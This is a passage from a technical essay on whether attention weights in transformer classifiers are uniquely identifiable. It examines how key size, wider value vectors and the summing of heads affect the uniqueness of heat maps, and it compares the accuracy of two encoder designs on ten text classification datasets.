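Naim and Asher also say they prove that efficient weights are never negative, which would make every row a probability distribution. The three-word text provides a counterexample. Start with the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which softmax can produce. Their dot product with (1, −2, 1) is 0.97, and the squared length of (1, −2, 1) is 6, so the part to remove is 0.97/6 = 0.162 times (1, −2, 1). What remains is approximately

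(0.818, 0.333, −0.152).

These numbers sum to one and give the original output of 0.03, but the last one is negative.

The error is in the proof by induction. Naim and Asher correctly prove the result for two words, but their step from n words to n + 1 fails. They write the last word's weight as one minus the sum of the others, then apply the result for n words to those others. That result assumes that the n efficient weights sum to one, the n removed parts sum to zero, and the two rows are perpendicular. Dropping a word generally breaks all three conditions. In the counterexample, the first two efficient weights sum to 1.152, the first two removed parts sum to −0.162, and their dot product with those weights is about 0.025.

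The efficient weights stay non-negative if the original weights are close enough to uniform, because the projection keeps the uniform part and can only shrink the deviation from it. Naim and Asher describe the weights in their experiments as relatively uniform, so negative weights may have been a small problem there. A head that concentrates on a few words is more likely to produce them, and people are also most tempted to read that kind of head's heat map as an explanation.

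Efficient weights still give the same output as the original ones, sum to one, and are the same for any two sets of weights with the same output. Someone who needs probabilities could instead choose the row with the smallest sum of squares among the non-negative rows that sum to one and give the same output. In the counterexample, this row is (0.97, 0.03, 0). It is also unique, but finding it requires an optimisation for each row instead of a single projection. Brunner and colleagues considered this kind of constraint and found the result hard to interpret, because its difference from effective attention no longer separates what affects the output from what doesn't.

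Both projections treat every change in the null space as a possible alternative, so the objection that Bhardwaj and colleagues raised about small keys also applies to these projections. If the head can't produce (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) or any other substitute for (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the original weights are already unique, and replacing them with one third on each word removes a difference in weight between the words that the head could not have avoided.

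## Making the keys smaller than the values

Bhardwaj and colleagues object that Brunner and colleagues ignored how a head produces its weights. If queries and keys can produce few of the alternative weights, a head's weights could be unique even in texts much longer than the value size, d_v. The key size, d_k, limits which weights queries and keys can produce, so a designer could rule out more alternatives by making d_k smaller than d_v.

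Brunner and colleagues are correct under their own definition, which depends only on whether the output determines the weights. But it makes sense to exclude weights that no head could compute, because they are weak alternatives to the weights shown in a heat map.

### The rank of the logits

For a text of d_s tokens, the logits form a d_s × d_s matrix, QKᵀ/√d_k. Q and K have d_k columns each, so the rank of this matrix is at most d_k. With 100 tokens and keys of 64 entries, at most 64 of the 100 rows of logits are linearly independent.

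Bhardwaj and colleagues first leave out softmax and treat the logits themselves as the weights. They prove that these weights are not unique when T has a null space:

1. Choose d_k rows of the logit matrix from which weighted sums can produce all the others.
2. Add a vector from the null space of T to each chosen row. The outputs of these rows stay the same.
3. Rebuild the other rows from the changed ones, using the same coefficients as before.

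Every row has now changed only by a combination of null-space vectors, so the whole output is the same. The rank is still at most d_k, because the other rows are still linear combinations of d_k rows.

The proof keeps the queries fixed and changes the keys. In the three-word text with T = (0, 1, 2) and d_k = 1, keys of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and queries of 1, 2 and 3 give the outputs 1, 2 and 3. Changing the keys to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) gives the same outputs. So without softmax, the weights aren't unique even with the smallest possible keys.

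### Recovering the logits from the weights

Softmax breaks this construction, because exponentiating a weighted sum of rows doesn't give the same weighted sum of their exponentials. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore work backwards from a candidate set of weights. The logit for position i and word j must be

logit(i, j) = cᵢ + log(weight(i, j)),

where cᵢ can be any number but is the same across row i. Adding a constant to a row of logits multiplies all its exponentials by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) includes a short proof that rows of logits with the same softmax can differ in no other way: equal weights have equal ratios, and equal ratios mean equal differences between logits.

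A head can produce the candidate weights if some choice of the constants gives the logit matrix a rank of d_k or less. Subtracting the first column of log-weights from every column gives the lowest possible rank, which is at most d_s − 1 because the first column becomes zeros. *Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention* (2026) likewise measures the rank only after removing the constants, since they don't change the softmax output.

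Alternatives chosen without regard to rank will normally reach rank d_s − 1, which is more than d_k if the text has more than d_k + 1 tokens. Bhardwaj and colleagues are therefore right that a head can't produce every alternative in the earlier proof. From this they postulate that attention weights become more identifiable as the key size decreases. In their conclusion, they describe this as proved, but their argument rules out only some of the alternatives, and the weights are unique only if no alternatives remain.

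### A thousand random alternatives

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the rank condition on IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, using a trained classifier with d_k = d_v = 64. For each review, they built 1,000 alternative sets of attention weights using Brunner and colleagues' method, with a random null direction for each row. They then took the logarithms of the weights, subtracted the first column, and measured the rank of the resulting matrix.

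They report that every resulting matrix had full row rank, although the zero column limits the rank to d_s − 1. Even at 66 tokens this maximum is 65, one more than the head can produce, so none of the alternatives could have come from the head.

This result was almost certain whether or not suitable alternatives exist. Low-rank matrices are a negligible fraction of all matrices, so random sampling will almost never find one. Similarly, a point drawn at random from a square will almost never land on its diagonal, although the diagonal contains infinitely many points. Changing every row at random made a low rank especially unlikely.

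Changing a single row of the logit matrix raises its rank by at most one. If the original logits have rank 63 or less, a head with d_k = 64 can therefore produce any alternative set of positive attention weights for any one row. Trained heads may come close to meeting this condition. *Loki* (2024) measured how many directions account for 90% of the variance of queries, keys and values in two Llama models. Queries and keys needed relatively few, while values needed nearly as many as they had entries. This is only weak evidence, because the remaining 10% of the variance may still bring the exact rank up to 64.

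### Alternatives that a standard head can produce

A better way to look for alternatives is to change the keys slightly and then correct the queries. Suppose that d_k = d_v = 64. The change in the keys shifts the output at every position, but each position has its own query, with 64 adjustable numbers. The output at each position also has only 64 independent numbers, because the rank of T is at most 64. By the implicit function theorem from calculus, the query can restore the output exactly after any small enough change in the keys, provided that the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the query is invertible. *Echo* (2026) gives this matrix as

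VᵀSK/√d_k, where S = diag(a) − aaᵀ

and a is the position's row of weights, written as a column. In a text of more than 64 tokens it is invertible apart from special cases.

The three-word text shows the effect with d_k = d_v = 1. The queries that go with the keys (0, 1, 2) are 0.69, 1.10 and −0.69. With the keys (0, 0, 1), they are 1.18, 1.76 and −2.30.

| Position | Weights with keys (0, 1, 2) | Weights with keys (0, 0, 1) | Output in both cases |
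|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.14, 0.29, 0.57 | 0.19, 0.19, 0.62 | 1.43 |
| Second | 0.08, 0.23, 0.69 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.74 | 1.62 |
| Third | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.05 | 0.57 |

All three rows have changed, all three outputs are the same, and both sets of logits have rank 1.

Some changes in the keys have no effect on the weights once the queries adjust, such as adding the same vector to every key, or doubling the keys while halving the queries. Apart from these, the keys can change in d_k(d_s − 1 − d_k) independent directions. With d_k = 64, that is 64 directions at d_s = 66 tokens and 2,240 at d_s = 100. So the weights of a standard head are normally not unique at the lengths where the random search found no alternative.

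If d_k = 32 and d_v = 64, each query has only 32 numbers with which to restore 64 output values, so it can't correct for most changes in the keys. Across all positions, the logits have d_k(2d_s − 1 − d_k) adjustable numbers that affect the weights, and keeping the output the same imposes d_s × d_v conditions. For 100 tokens, that makes 5,344 adjustable numbers and 6,400 conditions. When d_k is at most half of d_v, the conditions outnumber the adjustable numbers at any sequence length. This gives the postulate some support, although counting equations doesn't prove that a solution is unique and is little evidence about alternatives far from the original weights.

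### When the classifier reads only one position

The count covers alternatives that keep the output the same at every position. But the one-layer classifier of Bhardwaj and colleagues computes the label from the first position alone, so an alternative only has to preserve the first row of the output.

The key size does not restrict a single row. If d_k = 1, the first query is 1, and each word's key is the logarithm of the weight it should receive, softmax returns exactly those weights. In the three-word text, the keys (0, 1.10, 0) give (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and the keys (0, −0.69, 0) give (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). If the word embeddings are linearly independent, there is a key matrix for any choice of keys.

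Bhardwaj and colleagues trained this classifier with key sizes from 1 to 256. At every size, all the positive alternatives that Brunner and colleagues allow for the first row are still available, so smaller keys don't make the heat map that explains the label any more unique. In a deeper network, the key size may matter in the earlier layers, because later layers use their outputs at all positions. It doesn't matter in the last layer if the classifier reads only one position.

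### When the keys are fixed

Choosing new keys for each alternative may seem too generous, so a stricter test fixes the text's keys and values and varies only the query at one position. The query then has d_k unknowns, and the output gives d_v equations.

If d_k is larger than d_v, the query can usually vary continuously without changing the output. If they are equal, the matrix of derivatives is square and normally invertible, so any small change in the weights changes the output, though more distant weights may still produce the same one. The standard design already has this property because its keys and values are the same size.

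Weights can be isolated without being unique. If the words with values 0, 1 and 2 have the keys 0, −1 and 1, a query of −0.69 gives the weights (0.29, 0.57, 0.14), and a query of −1.39 gives (0.19, 0.76, 0.05). Both queries give an output of 0.857, but no query between them does. The weights also aren't always isolated. With the keys (0, 1, 0), every query gives an output of 1, because the first and last words always have equal weights.

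The output determines the attention weights uniquely if the keys vary in every direction and the values are an invertible linear function of the keys. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) shows this with a standard identity: the weighted average of the keys is the gradient of a function of the query, and the covariance of the keys is that function's second derivative. When the keys vary in every direction, the function is strictly convex, so its gradient is different at every query. The weighted average of the keys can be recovered from the output, and it determines the query and hence the weights. There is no reason to expect trained heads to meet the condition on the values.

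If the keys are smaller than the values, there are more equations than unknowns, so even distant coincidences should be rare. By this count, reducing the keys from 64 entries to 63 is enough, and reducing them to 1 has no further benefit.

The table compares the three cases for a text of 100 tokens with values of 64 entries. When there are more adjustable numbers than conditions, alternative weights normally exist close to the original ones.

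| Key size | All positions must match (6,400 conditions) | Only the first position must match (64 conditions) | Keys fixed, one query varies (64 conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 99 | 1 |
| 32 | 5,344 | 99 | 32 |
| 48 | 7,248 | 99 | 48 |
| 64 | 8,640 | 99 | 64 |

Requiring the head to match on other texts is even stricter. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves a counterpart of Konda's single-head result for layers with several heads. Heads with different query-key matrices are linearly independent as functions of the input, so the outputs determine these matrices once heads that share a matrix have been merged. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) derives similar constraints from a finite set of inputs. Given the trained matrices, the text completely determines the attention weights, whatever the key size.

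Whether smaller keys help thus depends on what may vary. If the trained model is fixed, its attention weights for a given review are already unique. If only the label has to stay the same, a different head in the one-layer classifier could reach it by attending to other words, even with keys of size 1. The postulate applies best between these extremes, when the queries and keys of a text can vary but the outputs at all positions must stay the same.

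### What small keys cost

Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge a plausible trade-off, since smaller keys give the head a smaller space for comparing words. With d_k = 1, each word's key is a single number. A positive query gives the most weight to the word with the largest key, and a negative query to the word with the smallest. If the keys of "dull", "plot" and "brilliant" are −1, 0 and 1, no position can attend mostly to "plot". If each key has two entries, the three keys can point in different directions, and a query can favour any word by pointing the same way as its key.

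Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Thin Keys, Full Values*, tested this limit by shrinking the queries and keys while leaving the values at full size. In one task, a small transformer saw eight random pairs of tokens, then the first token of one pair, and had to produce its partner. It reached 65.2% accuracy with one key entry per head and 100% with two. In another task, it had to copy the token eight positions back, and one entry per head was enough for 100%. A single head with one key entry can favour only the tokens with extreme keys, so the model in that task presumably combined several of its heads, which numbered four in each of two layers.

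Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, called this kind of limit the low-rank bottleneck. They proved that for any matrix of positive attention weights, there are query and key matrices that produce it, provided the key size is at least the number of tokens and the embeddings are linearly independent. They construct these matrices by taking logarithms of the weights, as above, and using an inverse of the embedding matrix.

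The paper's counterexample for smaller keys has two tokens, whose embeddings are the numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is always zero, so it must give both tokens a weight of 0.5. The zero embedding causes this, not the size of the keys. If the two embeddings were linearly independent, keys of size 1 could produce every positive attention pattern for two tokens. In general, when the embeddings are linearly independent, keys of size d_k can produce every positive pattern for up to d_k + 1 tokens. Keys of size 1 therefore first restrict the patterns at three tokens, as in the "plot" example.

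Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that larger heads improved accuracy. In a 24-layer model with eight heads, increasing the head size from 32 to 256 raised accuracy from 82.5% to 83.9% on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The F1 score rose from 88.5 to 90.3 on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. But the values grew along with the keys, and the model went from 130 million to 218 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of larger keys.

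A head rarely needs to produce every possible pattern, and simple patterns need much smaller keys. *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller, 2021) covers sparse patterns, in which each position attends to only a few words. It proves that, given suitable inputs, a head with fixed query and key matrices can approximate any such pattern with a key size that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. However, the constants in the formula are large. Suppose that each position of a 512-token text attends to one word, and every other weight must be less than a tenth of that word's. Even with the loosest tolerance the theorem allows, the formula requires about 4,300 key entries, more than the theorem permits at that length. The theorem therefore gives the rate at which the required key size grows, but not the size a classifier needs. The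 number of attended words also matters. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) describes a construction that averages q selected tokens, and the size of the construction grows with q.

Other tasks need large keys. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) studied a head that must return whichever of several vectors is closest to a given one. One head with keys as large as the embedding can do this to any accuracy. With keys of a smaller size r, the number of heads required for a relative squared error of ε grows at least roughly like (d_e/r)^(1/ε), even with only two vectors to choose from. The proof allows values of full size, so the small keys alone cause the difficulty. Adding a second layer lets far fewer heads do the task, at least for short inputs. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured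 Matrices* (2025) found a similar limit in trained models, which couldn't infer a regression rule from examples in their input unless the head size was close to the size of the input vectors.

Shrinking the keys seems to make ordinary language modelling only modestly worse. Yao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million training tokens. Reducing the keys from 32 entries per head to 16, 8 and 4 raised perplexity by 2.1%, 4.3% and 7.6%. In a model with about seven billion parameters, keys of 32 entries did as well as keys of 128 after 20 billion training tokens, with perplexities of 9.2 and 9.3 respectively.

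Classifying reviews may need even smaller keys. In the first layer of a classifier with one-entry keys, a given word at a given position has the same key in every review, so each head acts much like a fixed list of word scores. That could be enough to pick out "brilliant" and "dull". But good results with small keys can also come from reduced overfitting. On WikiText-2, which has only about two million training tokens, Yao and colleagues found that halving the keys from 32 entries to 16 improved perplexity by 1.2%. The same change worsened perplexity on the larger collection, and they warn that tests on small benchmarks can fail to show the harm small keys do to performance.

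## Widening the values, and what stays ambiguous beyond one head

The one-layer classifier computes its label from the first position, where smaller keys do not rule out any alternative attention weights. Wider value vectors can rule them out. If the rows of T are linearly independent, each row of the head's output determines the matching row of weights, regardless of key size. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore proposed a second design, in which each value vector has at least as many entries as the longest text has tokens.

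### Adding heads instead of joining them

Bhardwaj and colleagues call the standard encoder Con. It joins the eight heads' averages, each with 64 entries, end to end. Their other encoder, Add, gives each head values with 512 entries. It adds the eight averages entry by entry and multiplies the 512-entry sum by one 512 × 512 matrix that all the heads share.

Wider values can make different sets of weights give different outputs. In the three-word text, with the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1. If each value has a second entry, say (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the outputs become (1, 0.6) and (1, 0.2), and no two sets of weights give the same output. In Add, the rank of T can reach 512, the largest number of tokens the classifier accepts.

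Add can also do anything that Con can. In Con, the product of a head's value matrix and its slice of the output projection is a 512 × 512 matrix of rank at most 64. In Add, the product of a head's value matrix and the shared matrix can be any 512 × 512 matrix, provided the shared matrix is invertible.

This freedom requires more parameters. The value projections of the eight heads have 8 × 512 × 64 = 262,144 parameters in Con and 8 × 512 × 512 = 2,097,152 in Add. With keys of size 64, the matrices of the whole layer grow from about 3.1 million entries to 5.0 million. Any accuracy comparison between the two encoders therefore also compares a smaller model with a larger one. Averaging the values also takes eight times as many multiplications in Add. In BERT-base, which has 12 layers, 12 heads and embeddings of size 768, the same change would add about 78 million parameters.

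The number of parameters also grows with the length of the text. To keep the weights unique for 4,000 tokens, Add would need values and embeddings with about 4,000 entries. Eight value projections of that size have 128 million parameters in a single layer.

### Full rank up to about 380 tokens

When Bhardwaj and colleagues measured T in a trained Add encoder on IMDB reviews, its rank equalled the number of tokens in reviews of up to about 380 tokens. In longer reviews the rank was lower than the number of tokens, although the theory allows full rank up to 512. They attribute this to related words, whose vectors may be combinations of one another in a long text.

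An exact combination seems unlikely, however, because each position adds its own learned vector of 512 entries to the word's embedding, and 400 such sums would be linearly dependent only by coincidence. More probably, some singular values of T were small enough to count as zero. Similar words could cause this, as could multiplying the embeddings by two learned matrices, since directions that each matrix shrinks a little can become very short in the product. The figure of 380 therefore depends partly on the threshold for treating a singular value as zero.

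Bhardwaj and colleagues' threshold, about 0.00006 of the largest singular value, follows the default formula of PyTorch's standard rank function, *torch.linalg.matrix_rank*. According to the documentation of NumPy, another numerical library, its own default allows for rounding errors. Its developers chose that default because it is widely used, and the documentation lists other possible thresholds.

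A threshold for rounding errors is suitable for deciding whether a computer could recover the weights from the head's output. Recovering them means multiplying the output by the pseudo-inverse of T, which divides each component by its singular value. If the smallest singular value equals the threshold, rounding the output once shifts the recovered weights by at most about 0.002, which is too little to see in a heat map.

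The rest of the network doesn't perform this calculation, though, and such small differences may not affect it. Suppose the three words have the values (0, 0), (1, 0.001) and (2, 0). The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give the output (1, 0.0006), and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give (1, 0.0002). With the column of ones appended, the smallest singular value is about 0.0003 of the largest, five times the threshold, so the weights count as unique. But switching from the first weights to the second changes the middle word from the most attended to the least and moves the output by only 0.0004. For the label to depend on that difference, a later layer would have to multiply the second entry by a very large number.

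Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish structural identifiability, which depends only on a model's equations, from practical identifiability, which depends on the data available for estimating a quantity. They study only the structural kind. In the example, the weights are structurally identifiable, but a little noise in the output would make them impossible to estimate.

Konda measured how large this gap can be for the parameters of stacked attention layers. In one test, the outputs depended on the parameters in 52 independent directions, but a standard calculation with a cutoff at one ten-billionth of the largest singular value found only 40. In another, Konda estimated a single unknown parameter from a noisy output. The typical error was 0.5% of the parameter's value when the noise had a standard deviation of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 131% when it was about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, even though the parameter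 was uniquely determined in both cases. Konda deliberately chose parameters close to a point where the layers' outputs lose almost all their sensitivity, so the gap may be much smaller in trained classifiers.

Effective rank avoids a sharp cutoff. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) used it to measure how varied the token vectors are at each depth of 21 models. On average over seven datasets, the transformers still had 87.3% of their peak variety at the output layer. This is encouraging for using wide values in deep networks, because a layer that receives nearly identical vectors also computes nearly identical values. But effective rank combines all the singular values into one number. A matrix with 99 equal singular values and one zero has an effective rank of 99, close to the maximum of 100, yet weights can still move along the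 direction with the zero singular value without changing the output.

For a heat map, it would be more useful to report how much the output changes when a noticeable amount of weight, say 0.1, moves from one word to another. Measuring this change doesn't require a threshold, and readers can compare it with the size of the output.

### What the sum of the heads hides

The layer adds up its heads' outputs and passes on only the total. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that each head's share therefore cannot be recovered from the total. For n tokens and h heads of size d_k, finding one head's share requires n(h − 1)d_k further numbers, which describe what the other heads contributed. In BERT-base that is 11 × 64 = 704 numbers per token, or 360,448 for a text of 512 tokens.

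This claim is too strong for a standard layer. The 12 heads of BERT-base produce 12 × 64 = 768 averaged values per token, and the output projection is a 768 × 768 matrix. If that matrix is invertible, multiplying the total by its inverse recovers every head's averages exactly. For example, if two heads produce one number each and the projection puts them in separate entries of the total, anyone who knows which entry belongs to which head can read both contributions from the total.

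Cirrincione acknowledges in a remark that the map from all the heads' averages to the total is generally invertible, but still states as a theorem that no later linear map can recover one head's contribution. The proof requires two different averages to give the same contribution, which can't happen when a projection from 64 entries to 768 has full rank. The 704 numbers are unknown only to an observer who sees the total but doesn't know the projection.

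Cirrincione's numerical test doesn't support the theorem either. It multiplied each head's value matrix by a random invertible matrix and the head's part of the output projection by the inverse. The layer's output stayed the same up to rounding, but each head's contribution also stays the same, because the two changes cancel within the head. The test therefore shows that different value matrices can produce the same output, but it doesn't show that the heads' shares of that output are ambiguous.

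In Add, the ambiguity is real even for someone who knows every matrix in the layer. Eight averages with 512 entries each make 4,096 numbers per token, and their sum has 512, so 3,584 of them remain undetermined. The heads can't produce arbitrary averages, of course, since each must be a weighted average of the text's value vectors. A better count starts from the weights. At one position, the eight heads have 8(d_s − 1) weights to choose freely, because each row must sum to one, and the total imposes 512 conditions. That leaves at least

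8(d_s − 1) − 512 = 8(d_s − 65)

free dimensions. In a text of more than 65 tokens, other sets of weights therefore give the same total. Con has the same limit, because each of its heads has d_s − 1 free weights and 64 conditions. Add raises the limit for a single head's output from 65 tokens to 513, but it can't raise the limit for the layer's output, because all the heads write to the same 512 entries.

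An example with two heads and two words shows how this ambiguity can change a heat map. Suppose the words have values 0 and 1 in the first head, and 0 and 2 in the second. Each head's output on its own determines that head's weights, but the sum of the outputs does not. If the heads give the second word weights of 0.8 and 0.3, their outputs add up to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Weights of 0.2 and 0.6 give the same total, 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4. The second word's average weight is 0.55 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, so a heat map averaged over the heads would highlight the second word in the first case and the first word in the other.

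The residual connection adds the incoming vector to the attention output, which further obscures the heads' shares. Even in a standard layer, one can then recover the shares by inverting the projection only if one also knows that vector.

A researcher with access to the model can avoid these problems by recording each head's output before the layer adds them. Even then, one head may carry out only part of a computation. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) decomposed attention into simpler units and found that about 25% of them were spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposed a model's attention parameters in a different way and found that the components usually spanned several heads. One of the behaviours it traced was attention to the previous token, which sounds simple enough for a single head.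 Both papers studied language models, and the heads of a small classifier may share their work less. Still, one head's heat map could leave out part of the pattern, even if that head's output determines its weights precisely.

### Attending to mixtures of words

From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "brilliant" also contains information from other words. Brunner and colleagues ran two experiments to measure how much of the original word remains. They used BERT without training it for a particular task, on the 408 sentence pairs (21,723 tokens) from their paraphrase dataset.

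In the first experiment, they trained a linear map to recover the original input embeddings from a layer's vectors. They then checked whether the nearest embedding in the same text belonged to the right token. Even in the last layer, it did for 93% of the tokens, so it seems reasonable to label most positions in a deep layer with their original words.

The second experiment measured how strongly each vector depends on each input token. Brunner and colleagues computed the gradient of the vector at position j with respect to the embedding of token i, took the length of that gradient, and divided it by the sum of the lengths for all tokens. The result is token i's share in vector j.

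| Layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The two results are compatible. A vector can contain enough information about "brilliant" for a trained map to recognise the word while depending mostly on the surrounding words. In a text of 58 tokens, the average length here, equal shares would be 1.7%, so the position's own token still counts for about six times as much as a typical token. Gradients also measure only the response to very small changes in the embeddings, not how much information a vector contains. But a reader who sees "brilliant" shaded in a map of the twelfth layer will probably think of that word alone, although nearly 90% of the measured dependence is typically on other tokens.

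BERT's classification token is especially mixed. Brunner and colleagues found that its vector depended mainly on the tokens around the separator between the two sentences, most of all on those directly before and after it. They attribute this to BERT's original training, in which the model had to judge whether the second sentence followed the first. A classifier trained on film reviews may learn to collect information from elsewhere in the text.

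Wider values don't reduce this mixing. Even if the output of a tenth-layer head in a deep version of Add determined exactly how much weight each position received, we would still have to find out which words had shaped the vector at each position.

### One prediction, many sets of weights

A classifier with two labels computes one number, the probability of "positive". Even in a network with one layer and one head, that number can't determine the weights on three or more tokens.

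Suppose three words have the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the classifier's score is the sum of the two entries of the head's output. If the output is (u, v), the second word has weight u, the third has weight v, and the first has weight 1 − u − v, so the output determines all three weights.

| Weights | Head's output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.6 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.6 |

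The two sets of weights produce different outputs, so neither is a substitute for the other by Bhardwaj and colleagues' definition. But they produce the same score, so the classifier makes the same prediction with the same confidence, even though one heat map would highlight the second word and the other the third. Any weights that give the first word 0.4 lead to a score of 0.6.

In general, a row of n weights has n − 1 free numbers, and fixing the predicted probability removes one. The weights can vary in the remaining n − 2 dimensions without changing the prediction, except in special cases such as a row that already gives the prediction its highest possible value. With more labels, the prediction contains more numbers, but rarely enough to determine the weights. DBPedia, a topic dataset with 14 labels, has the most labels of any dataset that Bhardwaj and colleagues used. Its 14 probabilities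 sum to one, so only 13 are independent, which leaves 86 free dimensions for one head on a text of 100 tokens.

If only the label has to stay the same, the weights can vary even more. Suppose the classifier in the example outputs "positive" whenever the score is above 0.5. Then every set of weights that gives the first word less than half of the total weight produces the same label.

The next table applies these counts to the eight heads of the two encoders at the first position of a 100-token text. It gives the number of dimensions in which the weights can change, assuming T has full rank.

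| What has to stay the same | Con | Add |
|---|---|---|
| Each head's own output | 280 | 0 |
| The sum of the heads' outputs | 280 | 280 |
| The probability of "positive" | 791 | 791 |

Add removes all the ambiguity in the first row but none in the other two. Bhardwaj and colleagues' guarantee therefore applies to inferring a head's weights from that head's output. A person looking at a heat map usually wants to know instead whether the classifier could have reached the same label by attending to other words, and wider values do not change the answer.

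### Studying a single head

Unique weights can still help someone investigate what a particular head does. Suppose a head gives a large weight to "not" whenever an adjective follows. In Con, much of that weight could lie in the null space if the review is long, as much of the weight on BERT's separators seems to. In Add, every part of the pattern affects the head's output to some extent, up to about 380 tokens. Within that limit, moving weight from "not" to another word is certain to change the head's output, and an experimenter can follow that change through the later layers. Two heads are also easier to compare, because there is no null-space component to remove first.

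The ambiguity of one prediction also needn't extend to a head's behaviour over many texts. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* proves that a single number from the final token is enough to tell apart the heads of an attention layer with different query-key matrices, provided that one can vary the input. The proof uses texts of three tokens that depend on an adjustable number t. As t changes, a head's contribution varies in proportion to

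exp(st)/(2 + exp(st)),

where s depends on the head's query-key matrix. Curves with different values of s are linearly independent, so no combination of other heads can reproduce the same total for every t. One review gives a single point on that total curve, which many combinations of heads could match. A researcher who can feed the model a whole series of inputs has much more to work with than a reader who has one review, one label and one heat map.

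## Benchmarking accuracy on text classification

Smaller keys and wider values both change what the classifier can learn, so either could lower its accuracy. To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the one-layer classifier from scratch on each of ten datasets, using nine key sizes from 1 to 256 in both the Con and the Add encoder, which gave 180 accuracy scores.

### The datasets and the training

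| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training texts | Test texts | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 25,000 | ±0.4 |
| TREC | type of question | 6 | 5,452 | 500 | ±3.2 |
| SST | sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 3 | 8,544 | 2,210 | ±2.0 |
| SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 3 | 549,367 | 9,824 | ±0.9 |
| Yelp | sentiment of reviews | 2 | 560,000 | 38,000 | ±0.3 |
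| DBPedia | topic | 14 | 560,000 | 70,000 | ±0.1 |
| Sogou News | news category | 5 | 450,000 | 60,000 | ±0.2 |
| AG News | news category | 4 | 120,000 | 7,600 | ±0.7 |
| Yahoo! Answers | topic | 10 | 1,400,000 | 50,000 | ±0.4 |
| Amazon | sentiment of reviews | 2 | 3,600,000 | 400,000 | ±0.1 |

The last column gives the 95% margin of error due to testing on a sample of texts. For an accuracy p on n texts, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). On TREC, Con with keys of size 1 scored 0.836, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.836 × 0.164/500) = 0.032, or 3.2 points. IMDB has fifty times as many test texts, and its margin is 0.4 points.

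Bhardwaj and colleagues removed special characters from the texts and gave each word a random starting embedding. They held back 30% of the training texts for validation, except on SST and SNLI, which come with validation sets. They trained every classifier for 20 epochs (passes through the training texts) with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001. They reported test accuracy from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. With these settings, a classifier gets about 300 updates on TREC and about 197,000 on Amazon.

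SNLI needs a small change because each example has two sentences. The same encoder processes them separately, and the linear classifier receives the two first-position vectors joined into one. No attention weight therefore links a word in one sentence to a word in the other, although the task is about how the two sentences relate.

### Small keys score highest

The next table gives test accuracy in percent for six of the datasets, with Con before the slash and Add after it.

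| Dataset | d_k = 1 | d_k = 4 | d_k = 64 | d_k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.4 / 88.8 | 88.6 / 88.7 | 80.3 / 87.7 | 75.5 / 82.5 |
| TREC | 83.6 / 84.1 | 84.0 / 83.5 | 78.6 / 80.9 | 73.7 / 77.1 |
| SST | 64.3 / 59.9 | 62.7 / 62.8 | 57.4 / 59.2 | 55.4 / 58.6 |
| SNLI | 67.5 / 68.3 | 67.3 / 67.4 | 65.9 / 66.3 | 64.8 / 65.5 |
| Yahoo | 69.5 / 69.7 | 68.4 / 69.6 | 61.6 / 68.8 | 57.4 / 68.3 |
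| Amazon | 92.4 / 92.5 | 92.3 / 92.5 | 88.7 / 90.7 | 87.3 / 88.9 |

Con was most accurate with keys of size 1 on seven of the ten datasets and with size 2 or 4 on the other three. Its average accuracy across all ten fell from 83.7% at size 1 to 78.8% at size 64 and 76.3% at size 256. Add's average fell much less, from 83.4% to 82.3% and 80.6% at the same sizes.

Add's advantage over Con depends on the key size. At the standard size of 64, Add is more accurate on every dataset, by 7.4 points on IMDB and 7.2 on Yahoo. When each encoder uses its best key size, the two differ by at most one point on any dataset. The second comparison is fairer, since nobody who had seen these results would choose size 64 for Con. It still supports Bhardwaj and colleagues' main point, that making the weights more identifiable need not reduce accuracy.

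The results on full reviews and articles are more relevant to that claim than those on TREC's questions and SST's sentences, which are rarely longer than about 65 tokens. Wider values can make a difference to whether a head's weights are unique only in texts above that length, where Con's might not be. On the full reviews and articles, the two encoders' best scores are within 0.3 points of each other.

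### How much could be chance

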